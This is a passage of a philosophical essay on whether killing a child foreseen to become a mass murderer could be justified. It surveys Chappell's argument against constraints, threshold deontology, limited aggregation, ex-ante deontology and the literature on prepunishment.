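*Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) sets out the two claims that Setiya combined to define consequentialism: people should choose the act whose consequences they should prefer, and what they should prefer does not depend on who they are. Setiya concluded that a consequentialist in this sense does not have to kill if everyone should prefer five killings to one killing that prevents five. Cox and Hammerton reply in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (2021) that his account fails to capture some features of constraints. Even if it succeeds, it does not help a negative utilitarian, who ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain and so must prefer the child's death.

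Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian philosopher, accepted Setiya's claim about bystanders and used it against constraints. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), he describes a protagonist who could stop five murderers by killing a sixth person, which gives four outcomes to compare. The protagonist may do nothing, and five people die. He may kill one person and save the five. He may kill one person but fail to save the five, so six die. Or he may join the murderers and kill his victim for fun, and six die.

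The same four outcomes are possible for a child who will murder a million people. In the third and fourth, someone else commits the crimes after the child's death, as in Farley's story, where killing the young Hitler does not stop the war.

| Outcome | Innocent people killed |
|---|---|
| A. Someone spares the child | 1,000,000 |
| B. Someone kills the child and prevents the crimes | 1 |
| C. Someone kills the child to prevent the crimes, but they happen anyway | 1,000,001 |
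| D. Someone kills the child for fun, and the crimes happen anyway | 1,000,001 |

If killing the child is wrong, everyone should prefer A to B. Everyone should also prefer B to C by an enormous margin, because C contains the same killing plus a million more. C is no worse than D, because trying to save people is no worse than killing for fun. The order from best to worst is therefore A, B, C, D, with C and D possibly equal.

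But A and D differ by only one murder, and B and C both fall between them, so the difference between B and C must be smaller than one murder. So once someone has killed the child, whether a million people live or die matters less than whether one ordinary murder takes place. That is absurd, and Chappell concludes that constraints against killing are incompatible with taking killing seriously.

Setiya had come close to accepting the absurd result. In a passage Chappell quotes, Setiya argued that when only a wrongful killing can save someone, "the damage has been done", and their situation is already as bad as if they were going to die. This is hard to believe about the future mass murderer's victims. Many of them have not been born decades before the crimes, and preventing the crimes would surely avert nearly all the damage.

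A commenter on Chappell's post proposed separating how much wrongdoing an outcome contains from how bad it is. A deontologist could then say that killing the child is wrong and still regard B as the better outcome. Chappell answered that everyone would then have to hope that the killer goes ahead, and asked why the killer should care about avoiding a wrong that everyone ought to want. But a person can be relieved that someone else did a terrible thing and still believe that the victim had a right against it. Many people might feel this way on learning that a stranger had killed Hitler as a baby.

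A deontologist could instead say that what people should prefer changes once the child is dead. Beforehand, they should want nobody to kill the child, but once nothing can protect the child, they should want very much for the killing to have worked. Chappell (2022), in *Preference and Prevention*, restates the challenge as a conflict between wanting people to respect constraints and thinking it very important that an attempt at prevention succeeds. The deontologist would have to either explain why these preferences should not fit into a single ranking or give up preferring A to B, at least when a million lives are at stake.

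### Thresholds and the lesser evil

Threshold deontologists give up that preference in extreme cases. They would refuse to kill the child to save five people, but would allow it to prevent a genocide. Chappell's argument is still a problem for them below the threshold. If it is wrong to kill a child who will murder 900 people, then whether the killing saves those people must again matter less than one extra murder.

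A threshold deontologist who permits the killing need not claim that the child has lost any rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) calls such a permission a lesser-evil justification and contrasts it with liability, in which the person harmed has no right against the harm. Because the child's right remains, the good the killing does must substantially outweigh the harm. Many people also think the killer would owe compensation, which here could go only to the child's family. More controversially, some philosophers hold that victims of a justified lesser evil may fight back. If so, the child's parents might be permitted to fight off a time traveller who was acting permissibly.

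The child's surviving right also matters when there is a milder alternative to killing. Negative utilitarianism can favour killing the child even when fostering would certainly prevent the crimes, but a lesser-evil justification applies only when killing is necessary. Threshold deontology therefore requires fostering the child if that would work.

Philosophers rarely say exactly where the threshold lies. Many would accept killing one person by diverting a trolley to save five. They would not accept pushing a bystander in front of it to save five, but Pruss (2022) considers the view that saving five hundred would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many nonconsequentialists think harm is harder to justify if the agent intends it, and harder still if the agent uses the victim. On that basis, the threshold for killing the child should be higher than for diverting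 the trolley, because the killer intends to harm the child, but lower than for taking a healthy man's organs. Researchers have since asked members of the public how many people would have to be saved.

Pruss points out that someone could accept a threshold for the push without accepting one for every kind of killing. The person who pushes the bystander may intend only for his body to absorb the trolley's energy. Perhaps saving five hundred people justifies endangering someone's life in this way, while no number justifies an intentional killing. Killing the child would then be unjustified however many people were at risk, provided that it counts as intentional.

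Critics object that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, it is wrong to kill a child who will murder 999 people but permissible to kill one who will murder 1,000. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander made this objection in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000), arguing that nothing in deontology explains why rights should give way at one number rather than another.

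Michael Moore, who defends thresholds, compared locating one to saying how many stones make a heap. Nobody can name the exact number, but heaps exist, and one stone is not a heap. Similarly, a person may be sure that five lives are too few and ten million are enough without knowing where the threshold lies. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a precise figure, but it does not explain why there is a threshold at all.

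Classical utilitarians also have a sharp boundary, which was 750 units of predicted harm on the earlier figures. But they can explain that number, because it is the harm the death would do to the child and the family. To explain a threshold of 1,000 lives, a threshold deontologist would have to say how much weight a right has, and nobody has found a way to measure that except by asking which killings seem justified.

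In the simplest version of the threshold view, rights stop counting above the threshold and only consequences matter. Suppose that 5,000 children will together grow up to murder a million people, and that only killing all 5,000 would prevent it. A million deaths is far above the threshold of 1,000, so the simple version permits the killings, which save 995,000 people on balance. It would also permit killing 900,000 children for the same purpose. A ratio threshold is more restrictive. If each killing must save at least 1,000 people, killing 5,000 children would have to save five million, so saving a million is not enough. The ratio fits the idea of a lesser evil better, because each child keeps a right that only a large benefit can override, but the choice of 1,000 to one is no less arbitrary than a fixed threshold of 1,000.

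### Permitted or required?

Utilitarians think the killing is required whenever it has the best results. Most deontologists have thought that a lesser-evil justification only permits an act. Thomson agreed with people who say the passer-by may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. She suggested that they feel uncomfortable because he wrongs the man he kills, even though he acts permissibly.

Helen Frowe, a British philosopher, disputes the usual view that turning the trolley is optional. In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), she argues that people who have a lesser-evil justification for harming someone are ordinarily required to act on it when doing so would save others. She treats these cases as rescues. People have a duty to rescue others unless it would require too great a sacrifice from them, and if the victim's right does not make the rescue wrong, it does not remove the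 duty either. Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, rejects her argument and defends the usual view.

If Frowe is right, a threshold deontologist who thinks that saving a million lives justifies killing the child will usually have to agree with the utilitarian that sparing the child is wrong. The exception for cases that demand too great a personal sacrifice may allow some people to refuse. Killing an infant by hand could ruin the rest of a person's life, and someone might reasonably refuse to do it to save a few strangers, but it is much less clear that they could refuse when a million people will otherwise die. If Lillehammer is right, morality leaves room for a person who believes that the killing would be justified but cannot bring themselves to do it. Smart could excuse such a person from blame, but he could not say that they had acted rightly.

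### Giving suffering priority while keeping rights

In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), Mayerfeld gives suffering greater moral weight than happiness and defends a strong duty to relieve it. But the duty is only prima facie, and he leaves room for constraints on what people may do to relieve suffering. Someone with this view can agree with negative utilitarians about which problems are most urgent but reject what their theory implies about killing.

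The constraint makes the greatest difference to the ordinary child, because negative utilitarianism requires killing that child painlessly. If the child has a right to life, the small reduction in suffering is far from enough to justify the killing. That right would also protect the child from well-meaning people who think death would be a kindness.

In the predicted-harm case, the result depends on how strong the right is. If it is absolute, nobody may kill the child, and the priority given to suffering doesn't change the verdict. But people who hold this view must then let the mass torture happen, though they consider it the worst of all evils. Scheffler's question is especially uncomfortable for them because they can't play down the victims' suffering.

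If the child's right not to be killed has a threshold, giving extra weight to suffering makes it easier to justify killing a child who would become a mass murderer. Suppose the killing is justified only if it prevents harm to others worth at least 1,500,000 units, and the predicted crimes would cause 1,000,000 units of suffering. A threshold deontologist who gives suffering no extra weight must spare the child, while one who counts each unit double puts the harm at 2,000,000 and may kill. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture must still decide whether torture can outweigh a right. If any torture at all could, it would be permissible to kill the child to protect a single future victim from torture.

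## Whether harms to different people can be added up (from 1977)

The 1,000,000 units of suffering that the child's future crimes would cause are a sum across many victims, and no single person will suffer that much. If such sums have no moral importance, the main utilitarian reason for killing the child becomes much weaker. Few philosophers think that numbers never matter, but many want a theory on which a million deaths can outweigh one death and a million headaches cannot.

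### Separate lives

A person may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache, because the same person gets both the pain and the relief. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians reason about a whole society in this way, as if everyone's gains and losses belonged to one person. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, recalls Rawls's complaint that theories that simply offset some people's losses with others' larger gains fail to take seriously "the separateness of persons". Nozick similarly argued in 1974 that there is no social being that makes a sacrifice for its own later good, only different people, and that the person sacrificed for the others gets nothing in return.

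The child in the predicted-harm case gets nothing in return either, unlike the rebellious son, whom the rabbis expected to gain from an early death. But the victims are separate people too. Each has only one life, and the child's survival doesn't make up for losing it. The separateness of persons is therefore no reason to favour the child over any particular victim. It only casts doubt on adding the victims' losses into a total that outweighs the child's.

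Some utilitarians reply to this objection that we respect people as separate individuals only if we add up the harms to them. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that someone with two independent desires wants both satisfied. Someone who would be just as happy with fudge or chocolate alone as with both probably wants them only as means to satisfy one deeper desire. Similarly, someone who cares about five people separately will want all five to live. This is a good reason for saving five people instead of one. It is less persuasive about smaller harms, because a person can care about every headache and still refuse to trade a child's life for any number of them.

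### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that numbers matter in themselves. He imagined having a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek replied that the five deaths are worse for the five, but David's death is worse for David. If David owned the drug, he would wrong nobody by keeping it. Taurek thought that if David may put his own life first, someone else may do the same on his behalf. A person with no reason to favour anyone should flip a coin, which gives all six an even chance. Taurek would do so even if fifty people needed the drug instead of five.

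Taurek thought that people who count lives treat those lives like valuable objects. If an owner can save either five objects from a fire or one, and all six are equally valuable, he will save the five because they are worth five times as much to him. But Taurek held that a death matters chiefly because of what it means to the person who dies, and none of the five loses any more because four others die too. He held the same view of pain, arguing that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

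If Taurek is right, a million future victims give no stronger reason to kill the child than one victim would. But he would presumably not flip a coin to decide whether to kill the child. He said that if the five attacked David and took his drug, they would be murderers. So even Taurek, who gave numbers no weight, needed rights to explain why people may not kill to save themselves.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission depends on the loss being his own. A man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life because it is his arm. It doesn't follow that a third person, who would lose nothing either way, may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. Taurek accepted that this would be permissible, but Parfit could think of nobody else who did.

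Parfit also defended adding up pains. He argued that everyone understands what it means to say that fifty headaches over a lifetime involve more suffering than one migraine. Fifty people with one headache each would together suffer about as much as the person with fifty, in exactly the same sense. C. S. Lewis had written that a sum of suffering doesn't exist because nobody suffers it. Parfit answered that one might as well require somebody to feel the whole sum at a single moment. He suspected that Lewis had confused the false claim that more sufferers don't mean more suffering with the moral claim that the extra suffering doesn't matter. Parfit thought equal concern was the reason for saving the five: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

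Most philosophers agree with Parfit about the drug. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) accepts that five deaths may be no greater a loss to anyone than one death, but asks why the additional losses should then count for nothing. Annette Dufner and Bettina Schöne-Seifert argued in 2019 that a person who respects everyone equally can still think it better that more people survive. Spiegel (2025), in *The Possibility of a General Theory of Normativity*, objects that they never explain how something can be good for a group over and above its members, which was Taurek's original question.

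Parfit left open one way to resist the utilitarian conclusion. He pointed out that the most urgent claim may not belong to the people whose suffering would make the outcome worst. Someone could therefore agree that a million headaches are worse than one person's agony, and still believe in relieving the agony first. He also reported the philosopher James Griffin's idea that the intuitions behind negative utilitarianism are really about justice. If Griffin is right, people drawn to the theory by their horror of torture may only want priority for whoever is worst off. They needn't count toothaches and disappointments towards a total, the step that led negative utilitarianism to require killing the ordinary child.

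### One complaint against another

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a theory that rules out adding up harms to different people. According to Rüger's summary in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), an act is right if and only if it is allowed by some principle that no single individual could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, and the total amount of suffering is not a personal reason for anyone, so the theory compares one individual's complaint with another's.

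Suppose the child would otherwise live to eighty and the future victims will die quickly at forty. The child would lose eighty years and each victim forty, so the child has the strongest complaint, and a million victims cannot combine theirs. If the murderer will torture the victims first, however, each may have a stronger complaint than a child who dies painlessly. Scanlon lets people object to how others treat them as well as to how much they lose. This strengthens the child's complaint, because someone would have to kill the child but would merely fail to save the victims.

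Richard Ryder, the British psychologist who coined the word "speciesism", also rejected totals. According to his theory, painism, nobody can meaningfully add up the pains of different individuals, and the main concern should be for whoever suffers most. Painism can still favour killing the child. If the killing is painless and even one future victim will be tortured unless the child dies, that victim is the greatest sufferer, however many other victims there are. People who think a painless death is a terrible loss will object to painism for the same reason they object to negative utilitarianism.

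Scanlon's method does not easily explain why anyone should save five people instead of one. He answered that if two people's complaints are equally strong, a third person on one side should break the tie, because otherwise the third person's life would make no difference. Zhang replies that a lottery weighted by numbers would also give everyone's presence some effect. The tie-breaker also makes each person's complaint equally strong whether two people or a billion are on the larger side. Scanlon later wrote that this seemed to him the least satisfactory part of his book.

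### Limited aggregation

Scanlon had suggested that numbers matter only between harms that are serious enough to be "relevant" to one another. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this suggestion into a procedure for deciding whom to help:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would be without help.
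4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The helper should add up the relevant claims, giving stronger ones more weight, and satisfy the larger total.

Suppose a hospital can save either a child's life or some other patients from paralysis of the legs. The child's claim is worth 700 units, and each of the other patients' claims is worth 200. Paralysis is serious enough to be relevant, so four such patients outweigh the child by 800 to 700. If the other patients instead have headaches worth one unit each, 1,000 of them would also have a larger total than the child. But their claims fail at step 4, so the hospital must save the child however many headache patients there are.

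To tell which claims are relevant to the procedure, Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks whether a person with a weaker claim could permissibly put it ahead of the stronger one. Someone about to lose the use of their legs may spend their only dose of medicine on themselves even if a stranger will die without it, but someone about to get a headache may not. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, explains that this should matter to a third party because people cannot complain about missing a benefit they would have had a duty to give up.

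Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and readers of a philosophy mailing list. Of these, 63.9 per cent thought that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a life but that no number of headaches could. Another 31.2 per cent would save the life in both comparisons, and only 4.1 per cent gave the utilitarian answer that enough of either harm would outweigh a life. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably isn't typical even of philosophers.

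Limited aggregation protects some children whom classical utilitarianism does not. On the figures used earlier, classical utilitarianism requires killing a child whose future acts will cause more than 750 units of harm, whether that harm is one person's torture or one headache each for 751 people. Under Voorhoeve's procedure, the headaches do not count against the child's life, so they cannot justify the killing.

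### Reversals and cycles

Limited aggregation has difficulty with cases where people in the same group face different harms. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, describes a choice between saving one person from death and saving ten people from severe impairment. Suppose a death has a weight of 95 and each severe impairment a weight of 10, so the ten outweigh the one by 100 to 95. Ten people facing mild impairment, with a weight of 2 each, then join each side. Mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. The ten who join the dying person therefore count against the severe impairments, raising that side to 115, while the ten who join the other side don't count against the death, leaving that side at 100. The helper must now save the dying person's group instead, although both sides gained the same harms.

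Tomlin considers measuring every claim against the strongest claim on either side instead, but finds that this also has unacceptable results. In *The relevance view*, Mann responds to Tomlin by defending the original way of measuring claims.

Adding a third option causes another problem. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, considers a choice between saving one life, preventing 100 serious injuries and preventing 1,000,000 headaches. Compared in pairs, the injuries outweigh the life, the headaches outweigh the injuries, and the life outweighs the headaches, so whichever option the helper chooses, another should have come first. Voorhoeve would measure every claim against the strongest one in the set, which eliminates the headaches and leaves preventing the 100 injuries as the right choice. Mann agrees with that answer but thinks Voorhoeve's method goes wrong in other cases,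 and prefers to compare the options in pairs.

Another version of limited aggregation avoids both problems by drawing a fixed line. Death, paralysis and lost limbs are above it, while hangovers and broken fingernails are below. Harms above the line always count against one another, and harms below it never count against those above. Adding people to both sides therefore can't change which harms are relevant. The disadvantage is that if losing a finger is just above the line, enough lost fingers could outweigh a child's life, while no number of slightly milder injuries could.

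Zhang tries to explain why trivial harms don't count against a life. He imagines a stamp collector who could afford a rare stamp by hiding his uncle's asthma medicine and inheriting early. The stamp gives the collector no reason at all to kill his uncle, not even a weak one, though it would be a good reason to take out a loan. Likewise, Zhang thinks a headache gives no reason to let someone die, and that anyone who thinks it does has misunderstood what kind of value a life has. Because each headache gives no reason, adding more of them doesn't create one.

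He explains why numbers count between equal harms by giving each person in the larger group a complaint of their own. Suppose a rescuer saves Ann and lets Bob and Carl die. Bob can object that the rescuer thought saving Ann was worth letting two people die, but did not think saving Bob was worth letting one die. The objection gets stronger as the group grows, which Scanlon's tie-breaker could not explain. It assumes that two deaths are worse than one, so it will not persuade Taurek. But someone who accepts that assumption can say that the rescuer wronged Bob in particular, and did not merely produce a lower total.

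Zhang also answers Tomlin's reversal. He sets aside claims that could not affect the strongest one even indirectly, then lets the remaining claims cancel one another, starting with the weakest. The ten mild impairments on each side cancel out, so the helper still saves the ten people from severe impairment.

The philosopher Joe Horton thought that no version of limited aggregation could escape a related dilemma. Under limited aggregation, one person facing a major harm takes priority over a million facing minor ones. If fifteen people facing moderate harms join each side, the fifteen on the larger side outweigh the one major harm, and the million minor harms outweigh the other fifteen moderate ones. The larger side should then take priority, although the same harms were added to both sides. Zhang accepts this change, arguing that the minor harms previously had nothing they could count against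 but can now cancel the moderate ones.

These difficulties could arise in a realistic version of the predicted-harm case, because a mass murderer kills, injures, bereaves and frightens different numbers of people. They hardly matter when there are a million deaths, but could if the child would kill two people and frighten thousands.

### Many deaths and many headaches

Suppose that tormenting a child would cause 10,000 units of suffering and prevent 10,001 people from each having a headache worth one unit. Classical and negative utilitarianism both favour the torment, by a single unit. Limited aggregation forbids it, because each person would have a duty to put up with a headache to spare the child. The table compares this case with killing a child who will otherwise murder a million people. Its verdicts for limited aggregation are based only on how much the harms count, leaving aside any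 right not to be killed.

| View | One child's death against a million murders | One child's torment against 10,001 headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | Favours killing the child | Favours the torment |
| Limited aggregation | Lets the murders outweigh the child's death | Forbids the torment |
| Painism | Favours a painless killing if the victims will suffer | Forbids the torment |

If these answers are right, people who object to killing the future murderer seem to object because it violates the child's rights, while people who object to the torment are objecting to aggregation. The best argument for this diagnosis comes from turning both cases into rescues. Suppose the child is dying and a doctor has enough medicine to save either the child or a million other people. Almost everyone would save the million, but many of the same people would refuse to kill a healthy child to do so.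 The numbers are the same, so these people cannot be objecting to adding up deaths. Now suppose the doctor can either save a child from torment or cure 10,001 headaches. Most people would still help the child, even though curing the headaches wouldn't violate anyone's right against harm.

Tomlin makes the same separation. Someone can think that enough headaches outweigh a life in a rescue and still deny that anyone may kill to prevent headaches. Voorhoeve's 2015 paper considers only natural harms. If a time traveller spares the child, a future victim could make the same complaint as Bob and ask why the child was worth a million lives. The time traveller can answer that the child's life was not worth more than the victim's, but that saving the victim, unlike saving Bob, would have required killing the child.

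But the diagnosis is too simple for threshold deontologists, who think that saving one victim does not justify killing the child but saving a million does. A victim's claim does not get stronger when there are more victims, so only their combined claims can explain the difference. Threshold deontologists therefore need both the child's right, to explain why killing is wrong when few people are at risk, and aggregation, to explain why it might become permissible when many are. Limited aggregation then affects which harms can count towards the threshold, and would presumably exclude headaches.

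The headache case has weaknesses too. The totals differ by only one unit, so a theory that gives the worst-off person very slightly more weight will also forbid the torment. With 1 per cent extra weight, the torment counts as 10,100 units, more than the 10,001 units of headaches. But that theory still adds up all the harms, so it would favour the torment again if there were 10,101 headaches. Someone is relying on limited aggregation only if they would refuse the torment no matter how many headaches it would prevent.

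People may also object because they reject the figures. In one life, 10,001 headaches would mean one every day for more than 27 years, which the case assumes would be slightly worse than the torment. Someone who would choose the headaches over any serious torture rejects that assumption even for their own life, so their reaction isn't evidence about whether harms to different people can be added up. That question is at issue only for those who would choose the torment for themselves over 27 years of headaches, but would not inflict it on a child to spare 10,001 strangers a headache each.

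### People in suitcases

Some killings can be defended without adding up different people's losses, because they improve everyone's prospects beforehand. *Savulescu's Epidemic* (2013) discusses an example from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. An epidemic leaves people unconscious, and only one in six will recover. Doctors can identify a patient who would recover and use that patient's blood to save five others, but taking the blood kills the donor. A policy of doing this raises everyone's chance of survival from one in six to five in six, so even a completely selfish person would want it before falling ill.

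Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases* (2023) uses such cases to criticise deontology. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* retells the main one. Three people are shut inside suitcases, two on a railway track and one on a footbridge above it. A runaway train will kill the two on the track unless someone pushes the third into its path. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so pushing lowers each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three, and all three have reason to want the push for their own sake. Deontologists who permit the push for this reason hold what Kowalczyk calls ex-ante deontology.

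The same reasoning could support the torment. If 10,002 people do not know which of them will be the child, each can expect about 0.9998 units of suffering if the torment goes ahead and about 0.9999 if it does not. Opponents of aggregation therefore have reason to be careful about relying on prospects. They can hardly reject every such trade, though. Lazar points out that people drive to the shops for small pleasures such as popcorn and chocolate, and that over enough trips somebody is sure to die.

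Kowalczyk argues that ex-ante deontology goes wrong once people learn more. Suppose the suitcase is heavy and takes an hour to push, and halfway through it becomes clear who is inside. On this view, the pusher should start, because everyone's prospects improve, and then stop, because finishing the push would now mean certain death for a known person. The person in the suitcase ends up mildly traumatised, and nobody is better off.

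Refusing to push from the start also has a drawback. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagined a second track and footbridge, where all three suitcases contain sand. Each of three buttons moves one person to the matching place on the second track and topples whatever is on that footbridge, which stops the train there. Pressing A's button cuts A's risk from two in three to one in three and affects nobody else, so it seems right to press it. The same is true of B's and C's. But pressing all three kills whoever was on the first footbridge and saves the other two, as the push would have done.

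A deontologist could accept all this and still refuse to kill the child. Imagine three newborn babies and a sealed prophecy that one of them will grow up to murder the other two. A machine can painlessly kill the future murderer without revealing which baby it is. Using it lowers each baby's risk of an early death from two in three to one in three, so as far as anyone can tell, it is in every baby's interest. Then someone opens the prophecy and reads that the murderer is the baby in the left-hand cot. Using the machine would now certainly kill that baby, who would be in no danger from the murders if left alone.

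In the predicted-harm case, the child is already known to be the future murderer. Nobody can tell the child that the killing improves the child's own prospects, so defenders of the killing have to appeal to the number of victims or to what the child will do. They might reply that the child would have agreed to it before anyone knew who the murderer would be. But before almost any killing, there was a time when nobody knew who the victim would be. If that earlier ignorance were enough, it would also justify pushing a known bystander off a footbridge, which most ex-ante deontologists wanted to forbid.

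## Whether future wrongdoing makes the child liable now (from 1992)

If the child has already lost the right to life because of crimes they will commit later, a defender of rights can approve of the killing without adding up anyone's losses. The killing might then be punishment in advance, or defence of the future victims against someone with no right to be spared. Philosophers have examined both ideas closely, but mostly for adults who already intend to do wrong.

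### Punishment before the crime

In "Time and Punishment" (1992), the philosopher Christopher New imagined a case of what philosophers call prepunishment, which is punishing someone before they commit the offence. A driver named Algy and a police officer named Ben both know that Algy will break the speed limit tomorrow. In Ryan Lake's retelling, Algy will then leave the country, so Ben can't fine him afterwards. Ben writes the ticket today, and Algy pays it before speeding the next day.

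New thought that the objection to the ticket was mere prejudice. People who protest that Algy is innocent could mean either that he never commits the crime or that he has not committed it yet. Punishing someone for a crime they never commit is clearly wrong, but New saw nothing wrong with punishing someone for a crime they intend to commit and certainly will. He argued that punishment must correspond to real guilt, and that Algy's guilt is equally real whether he is punished before or after the crime.

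The philosopher Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that Algy can still refrain. He argued that Algy has a "window of moral opportunity" until he speeds, and that Ben shows him too little respect by acting as if it had closed. New answered that waiting is pointless if Ben already knows what Algy will decide. Milevski (2014), in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*, quotes New's comparison with kamikaze pilots. New thought nobody would find it disrespectful if commanders who knew for certain that the pilots would complete their missions had decorated them before take-off.

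Smilansky's objection is stronger against killing the child than against fining Algy. After paying his fine, Algy can still choose to drive slowly, even though he won't, whereas killing the child removes any chance to do better. But New's reply still applies because, by stipulation, the child in the predicted-harm case would never take that chance.

### Free will and foreknowledge

In *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007), Smilansky argued that compatibilists have no principled way to resist the temptation to prepunish. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely, and deserve blame, even if everything they do follows inevitably from earlier events and the laws of nature (determinism). If the police could predict everyone's actions perfectly, they would know that Algy was going to speed of his own free will, and a compatibilist would have to agree that he would deserve the fine.

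In *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, Beebee (2008) answered that the problem comes from predictability, not determinism. She imagines a world where nothing determines people's choices, but time travel is cheap and reliable. The police visit the future, watch Smith commit a crime, and come back to punish him for it. Smith could change his mind at the last moment, but the police know that he doesn't.

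Beebee's example is close to the baby Hitler case, where a time traveller also knows what a free person will choose. If she is right, Jonathan Sacks was wrong to think, in the case of the rebellious son, that freedom alone rules out certainty about how a child will turn out.

Bill Wringe rejected prepunishment without relying on any view about determinism. In *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, he argued that a communicative theory, on which punishment is meant to convey a message to offenders about what they have done, implies that prepunishment is wrong. Such a theory would rule out punishing an infant, who could not understand the message.

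### Kaiserman's defence

In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman looked for the mistake in New's argument and concluded that there wasn't one. In this version of the case, Ben arrests Algy and jails him for a night against his will.

Many philosophers believe that people can deserve things only for what they have already done. Kaiserman offers the counterexample of a security guard who apologises before searching someone's bag. The owner seems to deserve the apology because of what the guard is about to do, and if the guard then decides not to search the bag, the apology was unnecessary. Shelly Kagan has described a view of desert on which the good and bad in a person's whole life should match how virtuous or vicious they are over that life, so the date of a punishment is irrelevant. Even this view does not support killing the infant, because the infant's whole life would then contain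 no vice.

Another objection is that prepunishment cannot deter. A murderer with a finger on the trigger knows that nobody has punished him for this crime yet, so he has no prepunishment to fear. Kaiserman replies that it can deter people earlier. Suppose the police could punish 60 in every 100 murderers after the crime, another 20 only beforehand, and 20 never. If they punish people only afterwards, someone wondering whether to join a murder plot faces a 60 per cent chance of punishment. If they also prepunish the 20 who would otherwise escape, the chance rises to 80 per cent. Parents and teachers would also have more reason to steer children away from crime.

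The part of the defence most relevant to the child concerns duties. Kaiserman accepts that wrongdoers acquire a duty to make up for what they did, which can include bearing some harm to protect other people. The duty begins only after the wrong, but Kaiserman thinks others may impose the harm earlier if they know the person will acquire the duty. Suppose B works for the mafia and will certainly punch V tomorrow, although B does not intend to yet. Today somebody else is about to punch V, who can avoid the blow only by pulling B in front as a shield. Kaiserman thinks V may do this to B, although it would be wrong to do it to a random bystander.

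So a person's future wrongdoing might weaken their protection against harm now, even before they have any bad intention. This principle could not justify killing the child to prevent the crimes, though it may seem to, because B will acquire the duty only by throwing the punch, and a child who dies in the cot will never do anything to acquire one. If nobody could prevent the crimes, the principle might permit bruising the infant to save a stranger, since the child would still grow up to commit them.

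Kaiserman agrees that punishing a baby for future crimes would be repugnant, but argues that the timing of the crimes is not what makes it wrong. It would be just as repugnant to punish an old person who can no longer remember their crimes or feel remorse.

### Attempted murder

Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, argues that courts already practise prepunishment, which most writers on the subject have assumed could happen only in fiction. In his first example, modelled on Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report", mutants foresee that John will murder his former wife, and the police jail him before he can. In a realistic version, John's friends warn the police, and detectives follow him to her house and arrest him as he approaches with a gun. A court can then convict him of attempted murder. Greene thinks the police have different evidence in the two stories but the same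 concern, which is what John would have done if they had not stopped him.

Many American states base their attempted murder laws on the Model Penal Code, under which the crime requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards the killing, such as lying in wait. Greene considers two interpretations of this. On the counterfactual interpretation, courts punish the defendant for the murder he would have committed, and his intention and the step he took are just evidence that he would have gone through with it. On the actual interpretation, the intention and the step are themselves the crime. The Code excuses people who completely and voluntarily abandon their plans, which fits the counterfactual interpretation well, though supporters of the actual interpretation have their own explanation. Greene claims only that some real convictions are best understood as punishment for what the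 person would have done.

No court could convict an infant under the Code, because an infant has neither formed an intention to kill nor taken a step towards killing. But if the intention and the step are only evidence of what someone would have done, a reliable prophecy should be better evidence than a man walking up to a house with a gun. Someone who accepts the counterfactual interpretation therefore has to explain why the infant is not already guilty. Greene mentions a mixed view that would explain this, in which courts punish people for what they would have done, but only if they actually formed the intention and took a step.

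### Why the killing cannot punish a crime

Greene, like Smilansky, counts a penalty as prepunishment even if it prevents the crime. Kaiserman and Milevski deny that such a penalty is punishment, because there is no crime to punish. The dispute is partly about a word, but it matters a great deal in the child's case. New could defend Ben's ticket because Algy really does speed. But if killing the child prevents the crimes, the child never commits them, even if the killer is a time traveller who has read about them. The child is therefore innocent in the sense New meant when agreeing that punishing the innocent is wrong.

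Algy can pay his fine and then speed, but a dead person cannot go on to commit a crime, so nobody can execute people in advance for crimes they will later commit. The rebellious son, for example, dies before he can become a robber. Even if killing the child failed to stop the war, as in Farley's story, the child would still be innocent, because somebody else would commit the crimes.

Milevski concludes that retributivists, who justify punishment by what the offender deserves, cannot justify a penalty that prevents the offence it is for. Utilitarians can, because they only need the penalty to do more good than harm. Milevski counts this in favour of utilitarianism, arguing that people with perfect predictions would surely prevent crimes instead of waiting to punish them. This is persuasive if an hour's detention would prevent a murder. But Milevski admits that the same reasoning could justify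 detaining someone for a very long time to prevent a minor offence, and offers no solution.

The utilitarian argument also does not depend on guilt. It would apply equally to a child who would unknowingly spread a fatal disease. Anyone who thinks the future murderer has a weaker claim to life than that child needs an argument that does not rely on good results or punishment. Lake, who opposes prepunishment, points out that preventing a crime is different from punishing it, so whoever kills the child might do better to appeal to defence.

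### Liability and the falling man

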